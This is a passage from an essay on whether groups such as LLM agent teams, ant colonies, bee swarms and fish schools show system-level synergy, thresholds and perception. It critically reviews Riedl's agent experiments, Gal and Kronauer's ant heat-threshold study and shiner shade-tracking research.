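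Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the persona condition, each agent also received an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. Agents in the "theory of mind" condition had personas too, and were also told to consider what others might guess and adjust to complement them.

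For each pair of agents, Riedl measured how much information their guesses in one round gave about their joint guesses in the next. This is called time-delayed mutual information, and its synergistic part is the information that both agents' current guesses provide together but neither provides alone. Another measure tested whether the group's total error predicted its own next value better than the agents' individual guesses did when their separate predictive power was added together. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's next error, and whether all three did better than the best two of them.

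About 32% of groups showed significant synergy between pairs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. On the measure of total error, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant, which is no better than chance, but pooling the groups gave very strong evidence in every condition.

The theory-of-mind groups were the best coordinated. Three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error, whereas in the plain and persona groups they predicted almost nothing. But three agents' guesses predicted the error little better than the best pair's did. Riedl attributes this to agents seeing only collective feedback, so that they adjust to the total and not to particular partners. Only 18% of theory-of-mind groups showed significant synergy between pairs, compared with 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups. Coordination and synergy are therefore different, and someone who calls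 a group "one system" could mean either.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Synergy and redundancy in the early rounds predicted success only in combination, and each increased the benefit of the other by about 27%. This makes sense because agents in the game have to aim at the same total while making different guesses.

Synergy estimates from short runs tend to be too high, so Riedl compared them with estimates from scrambled data. One method swapped guesses among the agents within a round, which destroyed any stable roles. Another rearranged the rounds in short blocks, which disrupted the sequence of guesses over time. Riedl also simulated groups of naive agents that used the same halving search. These groups swung between too high and too low, and won only when the target was divisible by the group's size.

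The overall finding of synergy held up fairly well, but the comparison between conditions depended on the method of analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the naive agents' behaviour, only the theory-of-mind groups still showed significant synergy between pairs. With three levels and a simpler correction for trends over time, the groups in every other condition showed it and the theory-of-mind groups did not. Riedl argues that the comparison with naive agents is the stricter test, which seems right, but this reversal is a reason for caution about which groups were more synergistic.

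Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups running on three of them won about as often as the GPT-4.1 groups and also showed signs of synergy. Groups running on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed because the agents overcorrected together and could not break out of the cycle.

### What synergy leaves open

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a general standard by which a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They apply it to components inside language models, groups of agents, and people working with AI. The standard would at least give people who disagree about whether a whole is "more than the sum of its parts" something to measure.

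This method is difficult to apply to a large system because the number of terms grows so quickly that the full calculation is intractable for six or more parts. Someone studying a thousand ants would have to sample pairs and triplets, or measure only the overall balance between synergy and redundancy. Theorists have also proposed several definitions of redundancy, some of which rest on incompatible requirements. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or over what period. They recommend justifying these choices and checking whether the result holds under different ones.

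Synergy is not evidence of a mind. An exclusive-or gate on a computer chip has the maximum synergy possible for two bits, and nobody thinks the gate has a point of view. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition or consciousness from the results, and notes that similar structures arise in simple learning agents and models of contagion.

Synergy also does not show where one mind ends and another begins. Riedl and Rosas find synergy between people and an AI assistant, partly because people with the assistant did better even on questions that the assistant could not answer alone. Few people would conclude from this that a person and an assistant together form a third mind.

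A system that lacks synergy could still be a whole. Losing one part can destroy synergistic information, whereas redundant information survives the loss. An ant colony that has to keep working when it loses workers might do better if many ants carried the same information about heat. The colony could then respond reliably as a unit and still score low on synergy.

### How far apart the parts can be

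Schwitzgebel and Nelson could ignore distance because their robots' signals arrive almost at once. Signals in a larger system take longer. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal takes about 0.1 seconds to go 20,000 km, halfway round the Earth. A sphere with a radius of one astronomical unit, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, is about 300 million km across. Light travels through empty space at about 300,000 km per second, so a signal would take about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, to cross it.

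Whether a delay is long depends on how fast the parts work. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the physical limits on very large computers, compares the two with a ratio:

*S* = length of the system ÷ (signal speed × time for one processing cycle)

When *S* is about 1, a part waits roughly one cycle for a signal from the other side. The human brain is close to this, since it is about 0.1 m long, its signals travel at around 100 m per second, and a neural cycle takes about a thousandth of a second. One of Sandberg's imagined machines, Uranos, is a swarm of computers and solar collectors orbiting a star at a distance of one astronomical unit. Messages between its distant parts take 660 seconds on average, and each part can switch state in a trillionth of a second, so its *S* is about 670 trillion.

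A human mind acts as a whole over periods of a few tenths of a second. Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend at most 30,000 km before delays began to slow it down. A network covering the Earth is just about small enough, but Uranos is 10,000 times too large.

*Possible Psychology of a Matrioshka Brain* describes a trade-off for the designers of such a machine between a very slow system that works in unison and fast local processes that share their results after a delay. If every cycle of the whole system took 17 minutes, a year would contain about 32,000 cycles. A human-like mind running at ten cycles a second would complete that many in less than an hour. The slow mind could still be complex, because each cycle could involve an enormous amount of computation.

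Fast local processes seem more natural if the aim is to compute as much as possible. Schwitzgebel sees no compelling reason why the Brain must be as unified as a human being, and thinks some competition among its parts might be useful. But if the parts used too many of the Brain's resources fighting each other, it might not be right to call it a single Brain.

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post about planet-sized computers, calculates that a machine with a radius of 6,000 km could keep all its parts in step at 25 cycles per second. Parts running at a billion cycles per second could stay in step only within a few centimetres of one another. A large machine could therefore be an intermediate case, made of nested subsystems that are each in step internally but exchange messages with one another more slowly.

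Sandberg thinks layers of this kind might let a very large mind keep its unity at the highest level, and cites the human brain as a precedent. Fast, low-level systems handle much of perception and movement, and people attribute the results to their conscious selves, even when those systems did the work several hundred milliseconds before people became conscious of it. But this shows only that a slow top layer can represent the whole as unified. A similar layer on top of a society of separate minds could wrongly represent them as one mind.

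Because of delay, whether a system counts as one can depend on the period considered. What one side of Uranos is doing now can affect the far side within a day, but not within a second. An investigator using Riedl's measures might therefore find many small groups at intervals of a second and one large system at intervals of a day, and the two findings would not contradict each other.

### Choosing the scale

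The size of the unit is likewise an open question. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) argue that an evaluation of an artificial system's awareness should not assume in advance the scale at which to assess it. They define awareness functionally, as a system's abilities to process, store and use information for goal-directed action. Tests of individual drones reveal little about what a swarm can do, but treating every collection of AI components as a single agent may hide important differences.

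In one experiment, a swarm of robots handled boxes in a simulated logistics task. The experimenters varied how precisely the robots knew where the boxes were, and whether they could only detect faults in themselves or also diagnose them. Giving the robots the most information of both kinds did not make the swarm most efficient. An evaluator who scored the robots individually would therefore have picked the wrong swarm as the best.

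Meertens and colleagues compare the problem to the special composition question in metaphysics, which asks when several things make up one thing. They don't try to answer it, and recommend staying neutral about scale at the outset. This is sensible advice, but researchers can't stay neutral once they test a swarm, because they have to decide which robots belong to it and what counts as its response.

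Choosing which parts count as the system after seeing the data is risky. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, 120 triplets and 1,013 groups of two or more. For a thousand ants, the number of possible groups has about 300 digits, and some of those groups will appear synergistic by chance. An investigator crediting a colony with a feature should therefore specify which ants she means, and over what period, before she runs the test.

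## Thresholds

A threshold is the easiest of these features to measure. It is the strength of input at which a system becomes more likely than not to respond. To find it, an investigator decides in advance what counts as a response of the whole system, applies the input at many strengths, records whether the system responds each time, and fits a curve to the results. The threshold is the strength at which the curve passes 50%.

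Psychologists have used this procedure mostly on human senses, but it works on any system that returns to roughly the same state between trials. An ant colony settles down again within an hour or two. The procedure wouldn't work for measuring how high a nation's unemployment has to rise before its government falls, because both the government and the voters would be different by the second trial. The investigator also has to give the parts time to affect one another. In a computer built around a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun, a 15-minute disturbance on one side would be over before the far side could react.

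### The psychometric curve

A perfectly reliable system would never respond below its threshold and would always respond above it. Real systems vary from trial to trial, so the probability of a response climbs gradually. Plotted against the strength of the input, it forms an S-shaped psychometric curve. Investigators often fit a logistic function:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*x* − *θ*)))

Here *x* is the strength of the input, *θ* is the threshold and *b* is the steepness of the curve. If *θ* is 34 °C and *b* is 1 per degree, the chance of a response is 27% at 33 °C, 50% at 34 °C and 88% at 36 °C. Doubling *b* changes the chance to 12% at 33 °C and 98% at 36 °C but leaves the threshold at 34 °C.

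A threshold can move for different reasons, and signal detection theory separates them. The theory assumes that an observer's internal evidence fluctuates even when nothing outside has changed, and that the observer responds when the evidence exceeds a criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart the evidence tends to be when a signal is present and when it is absent. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires, and as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, it can shift with the payoffs for being right or wrong. Both can be calculated from the hit rate (how often the observer responds when there is a signal) and the false-alarm rate (how often it responds when there is none). *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives the usual formulas:

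*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose a smoke detector sounds in 84% of tests with smoke and 16% of tests without. Its sensitivity *d′* is about 2 and its criterion *c* is 0. If turning a dial on the detector lowers the rates to 50% and 2%, its sensitivity is still about 2, but its criterion rises to about 1. The detector then misses smoke more often, although it can distinguish smoke from clean air as well as before.

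Animals show the same separation. Alves-Pinto, Sollini and Sumner (2012), in *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics*, trained five ferrets to lick one spout if a tone sounded in background noise and another if it did not. Some sessions used a single tone level, which the experimenters lowered from session to session, and others mixed four to six levels. For four of the five ferrets, accuracy corrected for the criterion did not differ significantly between the two methods, but false alarms did. When the tone was faint throughout a session, most of the ferrets reported more tones that were not there, apparently because they were accepting weaker evidence.

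A colony that leaves its nest only at a high temperature might be poor at registering heat, or it might register heat well but need more of it before leaving. An investigator couldn't tell which from the midpoint of the response curve alone, and would also have to look at the curve's steepness and count how often the colony leaves when the ground stays cool.

### Heating the nest

Gal and Kronauer chose heat as their input because an ant senses ground temperature in much the same way wherever it stands and whatever it is doing. Clonal raider ants have no queen and reproduce asexually, so the experimenters could assemble colonies of workers matched in age and genes. They added one larva for every two workers and gave each colony two days to form a nest around its larvae on a 10 cm square of plaster at 26 °C. They then raised the temperature for 15 minutes every two hours. They kept the plaster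 damp because heat would have dried it, and these ants also react to dryness.

The first question was whether the ants were leaving independently. Three colonies of 36 workers each went through 24 temperature steps to 33 °C, a borderline temperature that does not reliably empty the nest. Either most of the colony left or most of it stayed, whereas independent ants would have left in roughly similar numbers each time. The average correlation between two ants' responses was 0.42, and none of 100,000 random reshufflings of the data produced a correlation that high. In three more colonies heated to 40 °C, the correlation between ants was 0.56 for timing and 0.63 for direction. A shared cause, such as hunger, could make ants leave on the same occasions without influencing one another, but it would not easily explain why they left in the same direction when the whole floor was equally warm.

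To find the threshold, Gal and Kronauer heated ten colonies of 36 workers to temperatures between 28 and 45 °C. They counted a response if at least 90% of the colony was outside the nest for at least 30 seconds in a row. The fitted response curve passed 50% at 34.12 °C, with a 95% confidence interval from 33.3 to 34.8 °C. These temperatures are heater settings, and the plaster's actual temperature could differ slightly. They tested each colony only about once at each temperature, so the curve describes the ten colonies together, and its steepness reflects both inconsistency within each colony and differences between colonies.

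Another experiment tested three colonies each of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 ants. Larger colonies had higher thresholds. Rockefeller University's *Ant colonies behave like neural networks when making decisions* reports that colonies of 200 stayed put until the temperature passed 36 °C.

Standard accounts of group sensing predict something different from this. In one of them, the wisdom of the crowd, a group pools many noisy estimates. If each ant's estimate of the temperature had a standard deviation of 2 °C and the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.6 °C for ten ants and about 0.14 °C for 200. A larger colony would have a steeper curve with the same midpoint.

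The other account is that a larger group notices more because it has more watchers. *Sensory collectives in natural systems* gives the example of bats that eavesdrop on neighbours that have found prey, and so find food beyond the range of their own echolocation. If each ant had a 1% chance of detecting a slight warming and one alarmed ant were enough to empty the nest, a colony of ten would leave about 10% of the time and a colony of 200 about 87% of the time. The threshold would then fall as the colony grew, but the observed threshold rose.

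The ants' response combines information about the ground with information about the colony, and Gal and Kronauer conclude that the threshold is not a fixed quantity the ants are trying to estimate. In signal detection terms, the simplest reading is that colony size shifts the criterion, although the experiment was not designed to measure criterion and sensitivity separately. Gal and Kronauer do not know why larger colonies need more heat to respond. Kronauer suggests that a larger colony may be harder to relocate. If so, the shift could be a sensible adjustment rather than a bias.

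A colony's threshold probably depends on more than its size. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, found that colonies of the same species defended themselves more when they had pupae than when they had no brood. A reported threshold is therefore incomplete without the colony's size and make-up.

### How ants that cannot count could produce the size effect

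No individual ant knows how large its colony is. Gal and Kronauer explain the effect with a two-stage model based on the timing of the response. In the first one to three minutes of heating, some ants became active. At borderline temperatures, the share of active ants after three or four minutes varied around one half, as expected if each ant were reacting independently. Over the next five to ten minutes, the intermediate values disappeared, and by the end of the heating either nearly all the ants were active or very few were.

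In the model, every ant is either excited or relaxed. During the first stage each ant compares the temperature with its own threshold, which varies from ant to ant along a bell curve. During the second stage the ants respond only to one another, and the temperature drops out of the equations altogether. This is a simplification, since the ground is still hot. Each ant receives the same social input:

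*h* = *Jp*·*m* − *N*·*Jr*·(1 − *m*)

*N* is the number of ants and *m* is the fraction that are excited. *Jp* is the strength of the excited ants' influence and *Jr* the strength of the relaxed ants' influence. When *h* is positive, more ants become excited until the whole colony is, and when *h* is negative they all calm down. Setting *h* to zero gives the tipping fraction, which is the share of ants that must be excited at the end of the first stage for the colony to leave:

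*m* = *N*·*Jr* / (*Jp* + *N*·*Jr*)

The colony's threshold is then the temperature that excites exactly this share of the ants. The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation, using a *Jp* of 50, a *Jr* of 1, and individual ants' thresholds that average 34 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C.

| Ants in colony | Tipping fraction | Colony's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10/60 = 0.17 | 32.1 °C |
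| 50 | 50/100 = 0.5 | 34.0 °C |
| 200 | 200/250 = 0.8 | 35.7 °C |

In the colony of ten, two excited ants are enough to bring out the other eight, but in the colony of 200, when heat excites 150 ants, the other 50 calm them down. This effect of colony size depends on the ants having different thresholds. If every ant had a threshold of exactly 34 °C, they would all become excited at once, and colonies of any size would leave at that temperature.

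The size effect arises because *N* appears in the calming term but not in the exciting one. If both influences grew in proportion to colony size, *N* would cancel out and the tipping fraction would be *Jr*/(*Jp* + *Jr*) at every size. Gal and Kronauer suggest that relaxed ants give off a volatile pheromone, which builds up as their number grows, while excited ants act by touch. An ant in a crowded nest can touch only a limited number of neighbours, so the excitement it receives depends on the proportion of them that are excited, not the total number.

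The split between smell and touch is a guess, and part of it looks doubtful. *The Alarm Pheromone and Alarm Response of the Clonal Raider Ant* reports that ants of this species have an alarm pheromone and that they leave the nest pile when an experimenter adds a live alarmed ant to an adjoining chamber. If excitement spreads partly by smell, it should also grow with colony size. The model still works in that case, because it requires only that the calming influence grow faster with size than the exciting one.

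Gal and Kronauer also consider a calming odour that marks the nest and stays the same when ants leave briefly. This fits their observation that colonies tend to resettle where they were. If excitement still works by touch, the tipping fraction becomes *N*·*Jr*/*Jp*, which grows in proportion to colony size and eventually passes 1. Beyond that size, no amount of excitement in the first stage would empty the nest. Experiments on much larger colonies could help distinguish the two versions.

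So far the model shows only that the effect could arise in this way. Because Gal and Kronauer chose the interaction strengths to make the simulated thresholds roughly cover the measured range, the match between the two is not independent support for the model. They hope to alter the pheromone levels in the arena and to create ants with a genetically altered sense of temperature, which would be better tests.

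The model also illustrates how a threshold can be a system-level feature without being a mental one. No ant in it has a threshold that depends on *N*, so the rise in the colony's threshold with colony size is a feature of the whole. But the rules for individual ants are enough to produce that rise, so by Huebner's principle there is no reason to credit the colony with a mental representation of heat.

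*Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (Chatterjee, Tzook and colleagues, 2025) reports how thresholds change with group size in longhorn crazy ants, which haul food home together. The researchers fixed the load to a pivoting rod so that it swung back and forth like a pendulum as the ants pulled. A robot then pushed against the motion for one to ten seconds with a force between 0.1 and 1 millinewton. A single leader ant exerts about 0.1 millinewton. Across 577 pushes on groups of 2 to 60 ants, larger groups needed stronger and longer pushes before they responded by reversing the load's direction.

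The threshold in this case is a line on a plot of force against duration, since a weak push can succeed if it lasts long enough. The mechanism also differs, because all the carriers are joined through the load and a larger group pulls harder, so the same push has less effect on it. Heat isn't spread more thinly over a larger colony, so the raider ants' result is more surprising.

Chatterjee and colleagues also measured how much effect a push of about 0.3 millinewtons still had five seconds after it ended. The effect was largest in groups of about 20 ants. Groups of two to four turned at once but soon wandered off, and groups of 50 to 60 mostly ignored the push. The groups that were easiest to turn did not stay turned, so a low threshold is not the same as useful responsiveness.

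### Psychophysical laws in a swarm

Psychologists also measure a threshold for differences, which is the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can reliably detect. They have found regularities in how people respond to stimuli, and these also hold in fish, birds and even slime moulds. In *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018) asked whether a honeybee swarm choosing a nest site might follow three of these regularities.

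Besides dancing for a site, scouts work against its rivals. A scout committed to one site may deliver a stop signal to a scout that is dancing for another, and a bee that receives several stop signals becomes uncommitted again. Reina and colleagues used an equation for the proportion of bees committed to site *i*, written *x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵤ is the proportion not committed to any site:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *γ*ᵢ*x*ᵤ − *α*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*x*ᵤ*x*ᵢ − Σⱼ *β*ⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ

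Commitment to a site grows as uncommitted bees discover it for themselves (the first term) and shrinks as committed bees lose interest (the second). It grows further as dancers recruit uncommitted bees (the third), and shrinks as bees committed to each rival site *j* deliver stop signals (the fourth). Better sites have higher rates of discovery, recruitment and stop signalling on their behalf, and a lower rate of abandonment. The swarm has chosen a site when 80% of the bees are committed to it. Reina and colleagues simulated the equation with a finite number of bees, so that chance could affect the outcome.

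Weber's law holds that the smallest detectable difference is a constant fraction of the stimulus. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 105 should need a difference of about 10 grams at 200. Reina and colleagues gave the simulated swarm pairs of sites and counted a difference as detectable when the swarm chose the better site 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty. The smallest detectable difference rose in proportion to the average quality of the sites, as the law predicts. But they varied the quality of the reference site by less than a factor of two, so this is a fairly weak test of proportionality. The fraction was smaller in bigger swarms and rose when bees relied more on signals than on their own discoveries.

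Under the Hick-Hyman law, reaction time rises linearly with the amount of information to process. In the law's classic form, that information grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so each doubling of the options adds the same amount of time. In the simulated swarm, each extra option instead multiplied the decision time, so the time grew exponentially. Reina and colleagues count this as agreement with the law because they allow the relationship between information and the number of options to vary by task. That reading is generous, and it would be safer to say only that the swarm took longer to decide when it had more options.

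Piéron's law says that reaction time falls as a power of the stimulus's intensity, so people react faster to a bright light than to a dim one. The simulated swarm chose between two equally good sites faster when both were better, and its decision times fitted the law well. Reina and colleagues point out that earlier work found the same pattern in any simple process that accumulates evidence at a rate proportional to the stimulus. A swarm that followed Piéron's law would therefore share a feature with both people and very simple circuits.

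All of this comes from a model. Its equation is based on field observations of bees, but the tests used no real swarm, and Reina and colleagues say their analysis holds only for the way they tied the rates to quality. They knew of only one earlier study that had looked for Weber's law in a colony, and it did not find it. In that study, *Not everything that counts can be counted* (2006), Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues offered colonies of rock ants a choice of nests with different numbers of entrances. The colonies could tell the nests apart, apparently from how much light got in and not by counting, but Weber's law could not explain their mistakes. Reina and colleagues reply that rock ants often split between similar nests and reunite later in the better one, so evolution may have put less pressure on them to choose well the first time. That explanation is possible, but it makes the prediction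 harder to refute.

Weber's law is better supported for individual members of groups than for the groups themselves. *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* reports that single ants respond to the ratio between two pheromone concentrations, and that this rule, combined with the pheromone they lay as they walk, explains the colony's trail network. The members of a group can therefore follow a psychophysical law and together produce a group-wide pattern without the group itself following that law.

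More recent experiments on ants test the swarm model's predictions only indirectly. Sasaki, Stott and Pratt (2019), in *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants*, found that single rock ants took longer to move when two nests were similar, as people do with similar options, while whole colonies decided faster. The colony result does not necessarily contradict the simulated swarm, which slowed down as its choice became harder. Making two nests similar by improving the worse one also raises their average quality, and Piéron's law would then predict a faster decision. The experiment does at least show that a colony's reaction times can follow a different rule from those of its members.

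Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, gave ten small colonies pairs of nests that differed in one, two or three respects. The colonies chose the nest that earlier work had identified as better more often when there were three differences than when there was one, and their decision times did not differ significantly. This doesn't test the Hick-Hyman law itself, because the experiment varied the number of differences between the nests, not the number of options. It is also unclear whether the number of differences improved the choices, because both three-difference tests paired a dark nest with a bright one, neither one-difference test did, and these ants seem to care most about darkness.

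### Whose cut-off?

Someone could object that the 34.12 °C threshold depends on the experimenters' choices as much as on the ants. Gal and Kronauer chose leaving the nest as the response, and counted it only when 90% of the ants were out and stayed out for 30 seconds. With other choices, they would have fitted a different curve.

The 90% rule could have produced a size effect by itself. At least nine ants in a colony of ten would have to leave for the colony to pass the test. If ants left independently of one another, the colony would pass half the time when each ant had about an 84% chance of leaving. In a colony of 200, each ant would need about a 90% chance. The larger colony would therefore need slightly more heat to pass, even though its ants were no different and did not influence one another.

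Gal and Kronauer repeated the analysis with other values for the share of ants and the length of time, and larger colonies still had higher thresholds. The two-stage pattern helps explain this, because a colony is nearly all active or nearly all settled by the end of the heating, so moving the cut-off between these outcomes reclassifies few trials. Independent responses by each ant would not explain the effect, since colonies of 36 and 200 would then have almost the same threshold, and their measured thresholds are about two degrees apart.

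This reply covers the cut-off but not the choice of which response to measure. Ants become restless in the nest before they leave it, and an experimenter who recorded restlessness would probably find a lower threshold. That threshold might not rise with colony size, since the ants seem to react mainly as individuals in the first few minutes. But people also have more than one heat threshold. Someone notices that a plate is warm at a lower temperature than the one that makes them drop it, and both thresholds are facts about the person.

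## Perception

Perception might be defined without naming any human sense. A large distributed system would perceive a feature of its surroundings if the whole system entered states that tracked the feature and those states guided what the system did, even if no single part tracked it. A system that perceives something can follow it as it changes and adjust what it does, whereas a colony that leaves its nest above a certain temperature responds to one quantity in one way.

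A state guides a system, rather than merely causing changes in it, if it helps the system reach the same end from different starting points. This definition borrows Levin and Resnik's minimum requirement for having a goal. The shape of a sand dune doesn't meet it. A dune is steeper on its downwind side, so its shape tracks the direction of the wind, which no single grain does, and the shape also affects how the dune moves. But the dune has no end that it moves towards, and it doesn't find another way round if something blocks it.

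Some philosophers would require more for perception. *Origins of Objectivity*, a review of the philosopher Tyler Burge's book of that name, describes his main concern as the difference between perception and "mere" sensory registration. For Burge, the difference is that perception involves constancy. A white page, for example, looks white in both sunlight and lamplight, although very different amounts of light reach the eye. The review considers the objection that Burge relies too heavily on vision, but constancy doesn't require eyes. A system has it if its state follows a feature of its surroundings even while the input to its parts varies for other reasons.

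### Following the shade

The strongest evidence comes from golden shiners, small fish that find shade as a shoal but hardly at all alone. In *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups* (2013), Berdahl, Torney and colleagues tested groups of 1 to 256 fish. They projected a moving dark patch onto a shallow tank, along with smaller ones that drifted at random, and scored each group by the average darkness where its fish were.

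Larger groups scored better. *Swarm intelligence in fish?* (Ioannou, 2016), a review by one of the experimenters, reports a significant gain even between 128 and 256 fish. A fish in a group that large is unlikely to notice that the group has doubled, so the gain probably didn't come from individuals behaving differently. According to Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013), the ability rose sharply once a group covered a large enough area. This makes sense if the group needs some members in lighter water than others.

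In the recorded tracks, fish slowed down in dark water and accelerated towards places with more shoalmates, not towards the dark itself. Slowing also packed them closer together, which made the dark area more attractive to the rest.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could track a gradient. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a fish's speed rises steadily from 2 cm per second in the darkest water to 10 in the brightest. Two fish swim side by side, 20 cm apart, with brightness 0.6 on the left and 0.5 on the right, so they swim at 6.8 and 6 cm per second. The fish on the right falls behind, its neighbour turns to stay close, and the pair veers towards the dark. If someone brightens the whole tank by 0.2, both fish speed up by 1.6 cm per second, but the difference stays at 0.8. The difference therefore has a modest kind of constancy that neither fish's speed has. Experimenters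 could look for this constancy in real schools by brightening the whole tank.

Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, argues that the school as a whole encodes an estimate of the light gradient. Two fish reveal only how the light changes along the line between them, so determining the gradient's direction requires a third fish off that line. In simulations based on Berdahl and colleagues' model, Heins combined the speed differences across a school into an estimate with a margin of uncertainty, then compared it with the true gradient. Accuracy was measured as the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guesses. Schools of 64 fish scored 0.97, an error of about 14 degrees. When Heins shuffled the speeds among nearby fish before making the estimate, the score fell almost to zero.

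This shows that the speeds contain the information, but not that the school uses it. Heins also predicted each school's next heading from the estimate and the school's previous direction. These predictions were better than chance, but less accurate for large schools. The margins of uncertainty were also too narrow. In schools of 128, the squared errors were about three times what those margins implied. Heins says a direct test would have to disturb the fish and identify physical quantities in the school that change as the estimate should. If a disturbed school consistently moved in ways the estimate did not predict, that would count against the account.

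The fish experiment is also open to doubt. Ioannou points out that the water was only 8 cm deep, which would have limited how far a single fish could see, so shiners may do better alone in deeper water. A larger group is also more likely to include an unusually able fish for the others to follow, and the experiment could not rule out this explanation.

In *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2017) ran a similar experiment with groups of 16 to 128. Their shiners again responded to neighbours and not to the gradient, but larger schools did no better than smaller ones. They suggest this is because their fish were slightly bigger, which made the largest schools too big for the dark patch. This explanation is plausible, since schools of 128 performed about as well as a school covering that area could. Still, the result is better evidence for the mechanism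 than for the effect of group size.

The same experiment included rummy nose tetras, which turn towards darker water individually and outperformed the shiners at every group size. Because each tetra tracks the gradient itself, crediting the school with a percept adds little to an explanation of how the school tracks it. A high score is therefore not the best evidence of system-level perception.

### Better-informed individuals

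Groups can also improve their members' perception without perceiving anything themselves. African electric fish detect objects by the way they distort the fish's own electric pulses. In *Collective Sensing in Electric Fish*, Pedraja and Sawtell (2023) found that the fish can also use a neighbour's pulses, which extends their range up to threefold. A fish's own signal weakens on the way to the object and again on the way back, while a neighbour's takes a shorter path to the sensing fish. When the experimenters switched on artificial pulses in a tank, fish reacted to distant objects that they had seldom or never reacted to before. Each fish perceives more because other fish are nearby, which fits Wilson's social manifestation thesis and gives no reason to say that the group perceives anything.

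People are an intermediate case. In *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* (Chirkov, Kurvers and colleagues, 2026), 621 people searched for a hidden moving target in a virtual arena, alone or in groups of five. A detector showed each player how close the target was but not its direction. When players could also see a coloured sign of how well each of the others was doing, they beat solo players whether the target was slow or fast. When they could see only where the others were, they had no reliable advantage with a slow target and did worse than solo players with a fast one.

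The players therefore needed a signal of who was in a good place, because seeing one another was not enough. Shiners don't need a coloured sign, because a fish that reaches the shade slows down, which draws the others towards it.

### Two kinds of loss

Rock ants appear to distinguish between dangers in different places. In *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015) housed 30 colonies in poor nests. In ten colonies, they removed every scout that left the nest during a half-hour period, as a predator outside might. They took the same proportion of ants, about 16% on average, from inside the nests of ten other colonies, and took none from the last ten. Each colony then had access to a good new nest and an excellent one further away, and the experimenters counted the ants in each nest every ten minutes for two hours.

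Colonies that lost ants from inside moved into the good nest faster than the control colonies, and those that lost scouts moved more slowly. After two hours, the share of the colony in the good nest differed by about 50 percentage points between the two groups. O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues compare this to a tadpole, which bends away from a touch on its tail but swims off in a random direction when touched on its head.

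Scouts find new nests, so losing them might slow a move even if the colony registered no danger. The experimenters reply that rock ants switch tasks easily, and that earlier work found ants more reluctant to leave the nest than a shortage of scouts would explain. Removing ants from inside the nest required lifting an outer cover and reaching in with a brush. The experimenters limited this disturbance by leaving the walls and an inner cover in place and finishing within four minutes. But they did not disturb the control colonies in the same way, so the evacuation may have been a response to the intrusion rather than to the missing ants.

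Even if the colonies responded to the losses, individual ants may have detected the losses themselves. Workers near the entrance could notice that scouts were not coming back, and ants inside could release an alarm pheromone. The colony would then have two separate reflexes and no state that compares one place with the other. The experiment is fairly good evidence that colonies respond differently to the two kinds of loss. The shiners are better evidence that a whole can perceive something its members don't.

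### With and without a centre

Nothing in a school of fish collects the information in one place. Other systems might have a centre, and in *Possible Architectures of Group Minds*, Schwitzgebel (2016) considers what difference a centre would make. He imagines 200 humanoids on a planet, in squads of ten, linked through an orbiting ship much like the ancillary mind.

In a central architecture, the humanoids send everything they sense to the ship. If a squad surrounds an airplane, the ship combines ten views into one three-dimensional percept and can direct one humanoid's eyes based on what another has seen. This takes a lot of bandwidth, and the squad may have to wait for instructions before responding to anything new.

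In a distributed architecture, each humanoid interprets its own view and sends the others a summary, which the ship only relays. The system then has ten percepts of the airplane, each from one side, and none of the whole airplane. Mixed designs split the processing between the humanoids and the ship. For example, a humanoid might react to sudden movements by itself while sending detailed images to the ship for slower analysis.

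The architectures also differ in how they can handle conflicting perceptions. Suppose a squad enters a meadow, where eight members smell roses and two smell daffodils. The ship could decide which flowers are there, using whatever else it knows, and all ten members would then represent the flowers that way. Without a central decision, the squad could adopt the majority's impression or compromise by representing the field as mixed or the flowers as probably roses. The two could also keep their own impression while knowing that the group had concluded otherwise. One of them might then pick a flower for someone who loves daffodils, or might defer to the group and give its own sense of smell no special weight.

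Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, tested ways for the majority to win without central control. Fifty small robots moved over a floor of red and blue tiles and had to agree on which colour was more common. Each robot backed one colour at a time, made noisy estimates of how common it was, and broadcast its choice for longer when the estimate was higher.

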